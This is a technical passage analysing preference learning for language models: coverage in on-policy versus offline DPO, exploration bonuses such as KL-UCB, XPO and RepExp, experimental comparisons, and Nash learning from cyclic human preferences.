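Moving probability to responses outside the dataset isn't always harmful. Developers have often noticed that DPO makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely. Consider three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each with reference probability 1/3, and a dataset that compares only the first two and favours the second. Fitting a linear policy to these labels also raises the score of the third, because it lies further in the same direction. When the log-odds of the second response against the first reach 1, the first has fallen to 9% and the second to 24%, while the third has risen to 67%. If the true reward is linear in the same features, the third response is the best, but without shared features the data would not justify the shift.

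### How one batch improves the next

New labels can do more than keep the policy near π_ref. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each update makes the policy's samples more informative, even without an exploration bonus.

They study policies of the form π_θ(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(θᵀφ(a)), where feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ lies within a distance R of zero. The optimal policy has weights θ*, and the true reward is βθ*ᵀφ plus a constant for each prompt. Coverage depends on the covariance of the features,

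V(π) = E[(φ − E[φ])(φ − E[φ])ᵀ],

where the inner average is over responses from π to the same prompt. A policy π covers π* with coefficient C if V(π*) is at most C times V(π) in every direction. The covariance is the relevant quantity because two samples from π reveal something about a feature only if they differ in it.

In the rare-response example, with one feature that marks the good response, V(π) is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that response. V is 0.0010 for π_ref and 0.0415 for π*, so the coefficient is about 42, much lower than the probability ratio of 957. A policy can also be uninformative because it is overconfident. Since θ* is 10, a policy with θ = 20 is as far from θ* as π_ref, which has θ = 0. But the policy with θ = 20 gives the good response almost every time, and its coefficient is about 20,000. Kim and colleagues therefore define C(r) as the worst coefficient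 of any policy within distance r of θ*. C(r) is at most e^(2r) and falls to 1 as r goes to zero.

Their lower bound applies to every method that learns from n pairs sampled from π_ref, including pessimistic ones. In the construction, π_ref gives one response nearly all the time, so most pairs contain that response twice. The possible optimal policies are almost uniform over d responses. To estimate θ* to within ε, any method needs at least about C(R)/ε² labels, ignoring factors of d, and C(R) can be as large as about e^R. Poor coverage thus multiplies the total number of labels needed, and collecting more data from the same source can't remove this factor.

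On-policy DPO works in batches. In each round the learner samples n pairs from its current policy, gets labels for them, and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone, always relative to the original π_ref. If the error in θ before a round is r, the squared error afterwards is at most about

A C(r)/n,

where A depends on d, R, β and the smallest eigenvalue of V(π*). A smaller error puts the next sampling policy in a region where C is smaller, so the same number of labels reduces the error further.

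Suppose R = 5 and C(r) = e^(2r), and the batch is just large enough to reduce the error from 5 to 1 in the first round. Treating the bound as exact gives the following:

| Round | Error before | C(r) | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 0.0069 | 1.01 | 0.0068 |

If all four batches came from π_ref, the error would be 0.5. Reducing it to 0.0068 would take about 21,700 batches.

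This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' lower bound, in which online DPO fails for a long time, because the first batch still comes from π_ref and the theorem requires it to contain at least about C(R) pairs, enough for the rare response to appear. The theorem's constants are also so large that with R = 5, β = 1/5, ten features and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, the required batch runs to hundreds of billions of pairs. The result is therefore useful for understanding how the number of labels scales, but not for deciding how many a developer should buy.

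### What the logarithm leaves out

Kim and colleagues summarise their result as a total of about C log(1/ε) labels for on-policy DPO, compared with C/ε² for pairs from π_ref, where C is short for C(R). Taken literally, the logarithmic total would be impossible for small ε, because estimating a win probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² noisy labels even with perfect coverage. The table above shows the same limit, with the error levelling off at about 0.0068 however many rounds of that size follow.

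Their detailed statement includes this cost. Ignoring other logarithms, the total is about the larger of

R²/ε² and C log(R/ε).

The logarithm therefore applies only to the part of the cost that comes from coverage. That part dominates when ε is larger than roughly R/√C, and the ordinary cost of noisy labels dominates for smaller ε. With R = 5 and C = 22,026, the formulas give:

| ε | On-policy DPO | Pairs from π_ref | Ratio |
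| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 86,000 | 2.2 million | 26 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 220 million | 881 |
| 0.001 | 25 million | 22 billion | 881 |

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, which is accurate for the factor that multiplies C. The advantage in total labels levels off at C/R², which is still large when coverage is poor, but both methods need a number of labels that grows as 1/ε².

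Here ε is an error in the weights, not a loss in J. The loss is at most βε², so a 1/ε² rate for the weights corresponds to the 1/ε rate for J in the earlier KL-regularised results.

The formulas assume that β is about 1/R, which keeps the range of rewards roughly constant as R grows. If the range is large, comparisons saturate and the bound for on-policy DPO gains a factor of about κ². The formulas also assume that the optimal policy belongs to the policy class and that V(π*) is positive in every direction.

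If C(r) grows quickly enough with r, the learner can vary the batch size, starting with a large batch, using smaller ones as coverage improves, and finishing with a large one to reduce the remaining noise. The number of rounds then depends on R but not on ε, and the first and last batches account for most of the labels.

### A design that needs two rounds

If the advantage of on-policy sampling comes from better coverage, a well-chosen dataset should provide much of it in advance. Kim and colleagues show this with a G-optimal design, a sampling distribution that minimizes the largest prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, with d features, some distribution keeps the suitably scaled variance at or below d for every input.

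For each prompt, the learner computes the distribution over responses that best covers their differences in features. It then computes a distribution over prompts, which sets how often each one is used. Together these give a fixed distribution, π_g. In each of two rounds, half of the pairs come from π_g and half from the current policy, which is π_ref in the first round. The labels on pairs from π_g limit the reward error on every response, so the policy after one round covers π* well. Samples from that policy in the second round then reduce the errors that matter for π*.

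The learner needs about dR²/ε² labels, where ε now measures the error in θ weighted by V(π*). Neither C nor the smallest eigenvalue of V(π*) appears in the bound. By comparison, the online method of Xiong and colleagues needs about d rounds and must compute a new exploration policy in each one.

Most of the improvement in the label bound comes from the design, π_g. Kim and colleagues prove that the squared error on any response is at most d² times the average squared error under π_g. Ordinary offline learning, with a single round of pairs from π_g alone, would therefore need at most about d³R²/ε² labels. For ten features, adding samples from the updated policy improves this bound by a factor of 100, whereas replacing π_ref with π_g removes a factor that can be exponential in R.

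With language models, π_g is hard to find. In the rare-response example, it gives each response half the time, so half of its pairs contain both responses, compared with one pair in 500 from π_ref. But someone has to know the good response exists before including it in the design. The algorithm searches all possible responses to every prompt, using features fixed in advance, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether it can avoid a separate computation for each prompt. Developers could approximate the design by choosing from a large pool of candidate responses, but a pool drawn from π_ref would often lack the rare ones.

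### Experiments with fixed and fresh data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an early controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. They trained an offline and an online learner with the same loss, IPO (a relative of DPO that fits a squared error). The offline learner used a fixed set of comparisons. The online learner sampled pairs of responses from its current policy, and a preference model trained on the same comparisons labelled them. A separate "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement in the evaluation.

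On four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, online training generally achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results came from a sweep over many settings and the online results from a single setting, so better tuning of online training doesn't explain the gap.

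Tang and colleagues tested five explanations:

- **Coverage:** Online samples might be more diverse than the dataset. The experiments did not convincingly support this.
- **Quality:** The dataset's responses might be too poor to learn from. This also failed to explain the gap convincingly.
- **Classification:** Offline policies might be worse at telling which response is better. In fact they were better at it, yet they generated worse responses.
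- **Loss function:** Losses based on pairs might suit offline data badly. The gap remained with a loss that does not contrast two responses.
- **Model size:** Larger policies might close the gap. It persisted as the policies grew.

Generating the dataset from a distribution close to the starting policy did reliably help offline training. This makes the finding about coverage easier to reconcile with the theory. The theorems concern coverage of particular policies, not diversity as such, and a diverse dataset can still contain few comparisons between the responses the policy is choosing among. The experiments used T5 models that were not state of the art even in 2024. Because the preference model learned from the same comparisons, the experiments also measure the benefit of fresh samples without any new human feedback.

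In a more recent test, Kim and colleagues used a fixed reward model to label the data for both on-policy and offline training. For summarisation, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with β = 0.1 and labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. On-policy DPO improved clearly over five rounds. The offline baseline, which made five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and sometimes got worse after the first pass. These results are averages over five runs, judged by GPT-5 mini. However, the on-policy learner received five times as many labelled pairs. A baseline with five batches of fresh pairs from π_ref would have separated the effect of better coverage from that of more data.

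The general chat experiments started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model and used prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. The starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Offline | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
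| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| PDFR | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% |

PDFR and REBEL learn from the reward model's numerical scores instead of sampled preference labels. In theory this removes the label noise, so the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n until the reward model's own errors dominate. But DPO had the highest adjusted win rate here. REBEL measures its penalty from the previous round's policy, so its target moves further from π_ref every round. Its win rate had dropped to 42.9% by the fifth round. A corrected version that accounts for the original π_ref kept improving and reached 44.1%.

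Fixed data did better in this test than one might expect from the theory's large ratios. Offline DPO achieved about 70% of the improvement that three rounds of on-policy DPO produced, and it was ahead of on-policy DPO after one round. It also scored slightly higher than on-policy DPO on tests of general knowledge, science questions and truthfulness, so using a fixed dataset did not visibly weaken the model's other abilities.

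## Does the starting model already produce good responses often enough?

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO, which has no exploration bonus, can fail for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Wu and colleagues proved that greedy sampling, which also has no bonus, has regret that grows only as log T. The two results are consistent because the constant in the log T bound is large enough to allow for the long period of failure. In practice, the length of that period depends on how often π_ref already produces good responses.

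### The same exponential in both theorems

Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 1, which π_ref gives with probability p, and a bad one with reward 0. The learner receives reward feedback and estimates the reward of any response it hasn't seen as 0. Each bad sample also returns 0, so the learner has no reason to leave π_ref until it samples the good response, which takes 1/p rounds on average. In each of those rounds it loses

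β log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p.

The expected regret before discovery is this loss divided by p. Since log(1 + x) is at most x, this regret is below β e^(1/β) for every p. That bound is about 2,200 at β = 0.1 and 24 million at β = 0.05. A rarer response takes longer to find, but finding it is also less valuable because the KL penalty for making it common is higher.

A bound of C log T allows a learner to make no progress for a long time if C is large enough to cover the losses. At β = 0.01, the lower bound for online DPO gives a loss of at least 1/8 per round for about 134,000 rounds, or roughly 17,000 in total. At the same β, the constant in the proof for greedy sampling is about 8 × 10⁸⁹, so a learner could fail for far longer than that without violating the greedy sampling bound.

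Neither theorem uses p, the probability that π_ref gives the good response. The greedy proof allows for the worst π_ref, and the lower bound is proved with a bad one. For a particular π_ref, the ratio π*/π_ref on the good response can't exceed 1/p, because π* can't give it a probability above 1. If π_ref gives the good response one time in ten, the ratio is at most 10, however small β is. The bound of e^(1/β) matters only when good responses are extremely rare.

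### How long each method waits

In the running example, p is 0.001 and β is 0.1. A learner that samples only from π_ref needs 1,000 rounds on average to see the good response, with a median of 693.

KL-UCB finds the good response much sooner. In the bandit version from *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bonus for a response with n samples is √(25.8/n). An unseen response counts as having one sample, so its bonus is about 5.1. The algorithm caps the sum of the average reward and the bonus at 1, so the good response's optimistic reward stays at 1 until the learner samples it.

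Assume that every bad response gets a reward of exactly 0, as it would from a correctness checker. For the first 25 bad samples, the bad response's bonus is above 1, so the cap makes the two responses look equally good and the learner samples from π_ref. The bad response's optimistic reward then falls to 0.72 after 50 samples and 0.59 after 75, which raises the probability of the good response to 1.6% and then 5.9%. The per-round probabilities of the good response sum to 1 by round 75. The average and median waits for the first good response are both about 68 rounds.

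The result depends on the assumption about noise. If rewards had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the bad response's average after 60 samples would typically be off by 0.13, enough to change the odds of sampling the good response by a factor of 3.6, so individual runs would vary more. Rewards that are always 0 or 1 justify a bonus half as large, which would reduce the median wait to about 25 rounds.

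The benefit of optimism depends strongly on p:

| Probability of the good response under π_ref | Average wait, sampling from π_ref | Average wait, KL-UCB | Loss per round while waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 68 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 121 | 0.12 |

The learner usually finds a good response before the bonus has any effect if one response in ten is good. When only one in ten thousand is good, KL-UCB reduces the time needed to find one by a factor of about 80.

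Other methods give very different waits when p is 0.001:

| Method | Feedback | Average rounds until the good response appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, unseen responses estimated at 0 | Reward | 1,000 |
| Greedy, unseen responses estimated at 0.5 | Reward | 9 |
| KL-UCB | Reward | 68 |
| Online DPO, ties go to π_ref | Comparisons | 500 |
| Greedy, second response from π_ref | Comparisons | 500 |
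| XPO, POPO or Li and Yan's method, with π_ref and π* as the only candidates | Comparisons | 2 |

The two greedy learners with reward feedback differ only in their starting reward estimates for untried responses. A starting estimate of 0.5 works like a bonus, because it rates an untried response higher than one that has already failed. With a neural network, the starting estimate depends on how the network generalises from other responses, so a greedy learner may explore well or badly for reasons that the theory doesn't cover.

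The two-round wait in the last row is also partly an artefact, because those learners are restricted to two possible policies and their bonus favours the right one. KL-UCB allows for every pair of rewards between 0 and 1, so it needs evidence that the bad response is bad. With a larger class of policies, the other bonus methods would also have to rule out false candidates.

The worst-case factor for greedy sampling, exp(2/β), is about 485 million in this example, which is 485,000 times the average wait when sampling from π_ref and about 7 million times the wait for KL-UCB. The proof bounds each of its two ratios by 22,026, but they are only 957 and 1 while the learner is at π_ref.

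### Few labels can still require many generations

KL-UCB reduces the number of labels, but it doesn't necessarily reduce how much text the model has to generate. Its policy is a reweighted version of π_ref, and the simplest exact way to sample from it is rejection sampling. The learner draws a response from π_ref and keeps it with probability exp((r̃ − 1)/β), where r̃ is the response's optimistic reward. Otherwise, the learner discards the response and draws again.

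In the example, the good response has r̃ = 1 until the learner samples it, so the learner always keeps it and labels it as soon as π_ref first generates it. This takes 1,000 generations on average, whatever the bonus. The bonus lets the learner discard most of the bad responses before labeling them, so KL-UCB needs about 68 labels instead of 1,000, but it needs the same number of generations. Once the learner has reached π*, each response it keeps still takes 957 generations on average.

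Poor coverage by the starting model can therefore make learning take a lot of computation even when few labels would be enough. If π_ref gave the good response with probability e^(−20), rejection sampling would need about 485 million generations on average to find it. Training the network to sample from the new policy directly could avoid generating so many responses, but only if learning from other responses also makes the good one more likely.

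Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi study the computational side of the problem in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025). According to Tuyls, Foster and colleagues in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), the earlier paper proves that exploring at test time has computational benefits in a simplified linear setting with frozen features, and shows that there may be computational barriers to running XPO, VPO and SELM in the way their theoretical guarantees require.

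Tuyls and colleagues turn the test-time approach into a practical method, RepExp:

1. Generate a large pool of responses to a prompt with the starting model.
2. Represent each response by the average of the model's last-layer activations, reduced to 512 numbers.
3. Pick one response at random, then repeatedly add the response whose representation h has the largest uncertainty hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ records the responses already picked.
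4. Send only the selected responses to the verifier.

If the good and bad responses in the example had perpendicular representations, the learner would use its second label on the good one whenever the pool contained it. A pool of about 3,000 responses would contain it with 95% probability, so the learner would need two labels and about 3,000 generations.

Tuyls and colleagues generated 6,400 answers to each question in most of the datasets. If the model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, about six of those answers would be correct, and finding the first by checking in random order would take about 900 checks. RepExp improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets, a programming dataset and an arithmetic puzzle.

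RepExp reduced the number of checks most on the hardest questions. On the hardest arithmetic puzzles, the Phi-4 model needed about a third as many checks with RepExp as with random selection. This fits the theory, in which exploration matters most when good responses are rare. But RepExp did not help the weakest models or made them worse, which Tuyls and colleagues link to poorer internal representations. A weak starting model may therefore produce fewer good responses and also have representations that are less useful for choosing which responses to check.

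Unfamiliar responses can also be useless. RepExp did not help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely words more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that less coherent text looked novel without being more likely to contain a correct answer. The same problem could arise with any bonus that uses unusual representations as a sign of uncertain reward.

Selection is most useful when checking a response takes far more resources than generating one. In an experiment with protein sequences, a model generated 2,048 candidates for each prompt. Random selection needed an average of 240.3 checks to find a plausible sequence, while RepExp needed 6.7. The checks used a structure-prediction program instead of laboratory tests, so this result measures how efficiently each method finds sequences the program accepts.

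Tuyls and colleagues also tried to guide generation directly by adding a bonus to each possible next token, so that the model wouldn't need a large pool of responses. On 200 hard mathematics questions, this method found fewer correct answers than ordinary sampling at small budgets, but more once the budget exceeded roughly 512 to 640 attempts, depending on the size of the bonus. It also required at least one extra pass through the model for every token.

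### Bonuses tested with comparison labels

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using a separate preference model to label the responses. Each of the three training rounds used about 20,000 prompts and one pair of responses per prompt, for a total of about 60,000 comparisons. The baseline, iterative DPO, used the same setup without the bonus (α = 0), so any systematic difference comes from the bonus.

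The scores below are for two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for response length) and Arena-Hard:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| One round of DPO | 23.3 | 19.2 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| Three rounds of XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the first round of DPO, before the bonus could have had any effect. That round raised the AlpacaEval score by 14.2 points using pairs from the starting model, which could equally have been a fixed dataset. Two more rounds with fresh samples added 4.1 points, although some of that gain may come from having three times as many labels. The bonus added 2.0 points. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding gains were 9.8, 5.7 and 2.3.

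Xie and colleagues warn that training runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as 3 to 4 points on these benchmarks, which is more than the gain from the bonus. They leave a fuller evaluation to future work. XPO was also slightly behind DPO on both benchmarks after the first round. On academic tests, XPO's final model scored higher than DPO's on five and lower on four. The largest difference was in school mathematics, where XPO scored 76.0% and DPO 72.9%.

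The experiment was a weak test of the theory for other reasons too. Its values of α were 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. With the first value, lowering a response's log-probability by 100 changes its term in the objective by only 0.001, whereas the DPO loss starts at 0.69 per pair. Both responses also came from the current policy, so the experiment didn't use the sampling rule that Xie and colleagues recommend for small β.

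The number of prompts may explain why plain DPO did so well. In the first round, the starting model produced about 40,000 responses. If a useful behaviour, such as checking a calculation, appears once in a thousand responses across many prompts, about 40 responses would show it. The learner can pick it up from those examples and apply it to other prompts, without any bonus. But if the rare response is the only correct proof of a theorem, two samples for that prompt are very unlikely to include it. What matters is therefore how often the model produces responses the learner can generalise from, which can be far more often than it produces one exact text.

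Another way to get more informative pairs is to generate eight responses per prompt and train on the best and worst. Xie and colleagues compared a model trained this way with XPO. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7, but lower on Arena-Hard, at 23.1. It also required four times as many generated responses as XPO.

Evidence on the other bonuses comes from the researchers who proposed them. Xie and colleagues note that the VPO and SELM papers also found that exploration helped. Chen and colleagues report that SE-POPO beat methods with and without exploration by a large margin, although its lead over XPO was small on most measures.

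Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, reports a larger gain than Xie and colleagues found for XPO. The method, PbPO, pairs a response from the previous policy with one from an uncertainty-maximising enhancer like that of Xiong and colleagues. GPT-4 labelled the pairs. The main experiments had 300 rounds of 32 pairs, or 9,600 comparisons. Jia averaged accuracy over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, with three random seeds.

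| Method | LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 65.9% |
| Online DPO, 300 rounds | 50.8% | 67.2% |
| PbPO, 100 rounds | 52.7% | 69.2% |
| PbPO, 300 rounds | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The PbPO results are for the version whose reward model scores each token. It did better after 100 rounds (3,200 comparisons) than online DPO did after 300. Fresh data without exploration helped little in this test, since online DPO beat offline DPO by only 1.1 and 1.3 points.

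However, PbPO differs from online DPO in more than its exploration. It trains a separate reward model and optimises the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the labels reasonably well. Jia calls this "reward-aware exploration", but it is closer to the pessimism of offline methods. Final performance fell when Jia removed the enhancer and took both responses from the reference policy, and it fell much more when Jia removed the pessimistic step. The enhancer seems to help, but exploration can't explain all of PbPO's lead over online DPO.

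### Bonuses tested with a correctness checker

Mathematics problems give a clearer test, because a checker can verify each answer. The usual training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. Tuyls and colleagues point out that such training makes no progress if the starting model almost never answers correctly.

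They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO and with a version that adds a bonus to the checker's score. The bonus is again hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ computed from all the answers in the group, so an answer gets a larger bonus if it is unlike the others. Suppose all representations have length 1, seven of eight answers share the same one, and the eighth answer's is perpendicular to it. With λ = 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of 0.125 and the eighth gets 0.5, before scaling and without centring the representations.

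The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a question that a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, pass@256 is about 23%. Pass@k at large k therefore shows whether a model can still produce rare correct answers.

Ordinary GRPO improved pass@k for small k but fell below the starting model for large k. It made common correct answers more frequent but lost some rare ones. The bonus largely prevented this loss, though it slightly reduced pass@k for small k. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO model did with 256. Across the three mathematics benchmarks, it matched GRPO's pass@256 with 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts.

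These savings are in attempts after training, so they don't show that the bonus reduces the number of labels needed during training. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and Tuyls and colleagues used them for both validation and testing. They trained the model for AIME on 4,096 problems from another dataset, and the model for the MATH benchmark on 7,500 problems.

Some of RepExp's benefit may come from rewarding diversity in general. Another method, Unlikeliness, gives correct answers more reward when the current policy was less likely to produce them, without using the model's representations. On AIME 2024, it did slightly better than RepExp up to k = 64 and worse for larger k. On the other two benchmarks, RepExp roughly matched or outperformed it for k ≥ 2.

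Tuyls and colleagues found that answers from the model trained with the bonus were less probable under the starting model, whereas GRPO's answers were more probable. They take this as a sign that the bonus can lead to new behaviour, not just make existing behaviour more common. However, the starting model might still have found the correct answers among them with a reasonable number of samples, even though such answers are unusual for it.

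A more important limit is that the method gives no bonus when every answer in a group is wrong, because Tuyls and colleagues found that adding one hurt performance. In theory, exploration should be most useful on these questions, where ordinary sampling has failed. The method also resets Σ with each batch, so an answer can earn a bonus even if the model has tried the same approach many times before. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bonus can preserve variety among answers, but weaker evidence that it helps a model find the first correct one.

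### What a decisive experiment would measure

These experiments leave open whether a bonus helps by discovering rare responses or in some other way, such as keeping the policy from becoming too narrow. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the starting model answers each question correctly before training. They could then compare three learners with the same number of labels and the same amount of generated text. One would sample only from π_ref, another from its current policy, and a third from its current policy with a bonus. The difference in performance between the first two would measure the value of fresh data, and the difference between the last two, the value of the bonus.

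If the bonus helps by discovering correct answers, it should make little difference on questions that the starting model often gets right, and a large difference on those where the model is expected to produce fewer than one correct answer within the label budget. A similar gain regardless of how often the starting model is right would suggest that the bonus helps in some other way. Researchers should also include groups of related questions, because a learner might solve one by generalising from another.

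Finding questions that a model can solve only rarely takes many samples. For their test of guided generation, Tuyls and colleagues discarded questions that another model, GPT-4o mini, had failed to answer in 1,024 attempts. But a model with a 0.3% success rate on a question has about a 5% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so some of the discarded questions may have been solvable. Such rarely solved questions are the most useful for testing exploration, but estimating the success rate on each one would take thousands of attempts.

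The experiment would also need about nine training runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. This assumes that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible given the differences of 3 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues mention.

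## Does one true reward generate the feedback?

Most of the bounds so far assume that a single reward function r* generates the labels. This assumption can fail if no reward function fits people's preferences, or if the labels come from something that only approximates the reward the developer cares about, such as a learned reward model or an AI judge.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose people prefer A to B in two thirds of comparisons, B to C in two thirds, and C to A in two thirds. No reward function can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If the labels cover the three pairs equally, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. It therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair, which is off by 1/6 however many labels the learner collects.

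Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) obtain this cycle in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* from three equal-sized groups. One always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the third C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The same percentages arise if the groups instead rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so a population can have cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent.

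When preferences form a cycle, the fitted reward depends on which policy collected the labels. If nearly every pair includes A, the fitted reward ranks C above A and A above B, and predicts that C beats B 80% of the time, although C actually loses to B two times in three. If nearly every pair includes C, B ranks highest, and if nearly every pair includes B, A ranks highest. With a weak KL penalty and enough labels, a learner that refits only to its latest batch can therefore move from A to C to B and back to A indefinitely.

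It is unclear how often this happens with real annotators. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological studies of intransitive choice and adds that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. The 70% figure is weak evidence, because noise alone could explain it. If the typical reward gap is 1, even the true reward predicts only 73% of labels correctly.

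Ye and colleagues also trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one that scores each response separately and one that reads both together. The judge that read both was more accurate on reasoning (94.8% against 87.8%) and about as accurate on chat. But reading two responses side by side may make mistakes easier to spot, so this result doesn't show that the preferences were cyclic.

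### The equilibrium policy

Without a reward, the learner can still estimate P(a beats b) for every pair and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Munos and colleagues set this up as a game between two policies with the payoff

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

The learner chooses π to maximise J and an opponent chooses π′ to minimise it. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the KL terms make J strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π′, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, and its value is 1/2. The equilibrium policy satisfies

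π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(P(a beats π*)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the usual formula with a response's win rate against π* in place of its reward.

In the cycle, suppose π_ref gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 63% of the time, B 7% and C 30%. With β = 0.01, it gives A 34%, B 29% and C 37%, and the shares approach a third each as β goes to zero.

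Munos and colleagues argue that this kind of mixture represents a divided population better than a reward does. If the group that prefers A to B is slightly smaller than the others, B gets a slightly higher fitted reward, and a policy that only maximises reward always gives B, whereas it always gives A if the group is slightly larger. The equilibrium barely changes between the two cases. However, much of this contrast arises because the reward policy has no KL penalty. If the group's share is one percentage point below a third, the fitted rewards of A and B differ by only 0.02, so with a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, a KL-regularised reward policy gives B 37% of the time, C 33% and A 30%.

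The game also changes the objective when a true reward exists. In the rare-response example, a reward gap of 1 becomes a gap of only 0.231 in win probability. With β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives the good response 1% of the time, compared with 96% under the reward objective. Matching the 96% would require β = 0.023, so a β chosen for one objective can't be carried over to the other.

Even when P is known, the equilibrium still has to be computed. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of itself and π_ref. After n steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(β²(n + 1)). With β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, although these steps use no new labels.

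They tested a neural version on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The best version beat an ordinary RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, but they caution that the two methods relied on different learned judges. Three of the trained models also formed a cycle. One Nash-trained model beat the RLHF model, which beat a model trained by self-play, which beat the Nash-trained one. Each won only about 51% of the time, so the cycle could be sampling error.

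### Regret against the strongest opponent

In a game, the learner's loss in one round is

1/2 − min over π′ of J(π, π′),

which is how far the policy falls below an even contest when it meets the opponent that does best against it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same measure. Regret adds up this loss over the rounds. The worst-case opponent is essential. In the cycle, a policy that always gives A wins exactly half its comparisons with a policy that picks uniformly at random, but without a KL penalty it loses 1/6 per round against an opponent that always gives C.

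Ye and colleagues gave the first sample-complexity bound for the KL-regularised game. Their learner fits P̂ by maximum likelihood from a class of N candidates and computes the equilibrium policy for P̂, which generates one response in each pair. An enhancer generates the other, as in the reward-based method of Xiong and colleagues. The learner needs about 2d batches, where d is the eluder dimension of the preference class. Each batch has about 36d/ε² labels, times a logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 20 batches of 36,000 labels, or 720,000 labels before the logarithmic factor. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true P and that the learner can compute equilibria exactly.

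Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using a learned preference model in place of people. They chose the second response by running a tournament among four samples. The final model beat an offline model trained with the IPO loss in 78% of comparisons, while offline DPO won 41% against the same opponent. The experiment did not include an online reward-based learner, so the gain may come from fresh data rather than from dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption.

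Wu and colleagues removed the enhancer and improved the regret rate. Their greedy learner samples one response from the equilibrium policy for P̂ and the other from π_ref, and its regret grows only as d log(NT/δ).

The proof first turns the game back into a reward problem. Let π′ be the strongest opponent of the learner's policy π̂. With π′ fixed as the opponent, a response's probability of beating it serves as the reward, so the squared-error bound for KL-regularised rewards applies. The error arises because P̂ is inaccurate and because the learner computed its policy for the opponent π̂ instead of π′. But π′ and π̂ are both reweightings of π_ref, one using true win rates against π̂ and the other using estimated ones. If the estimates are accurate, the two policies are close, so both sources of error shrink together. The last step uses the bounded-ratio lemma to replace all these policies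 with the ones that produced the data.

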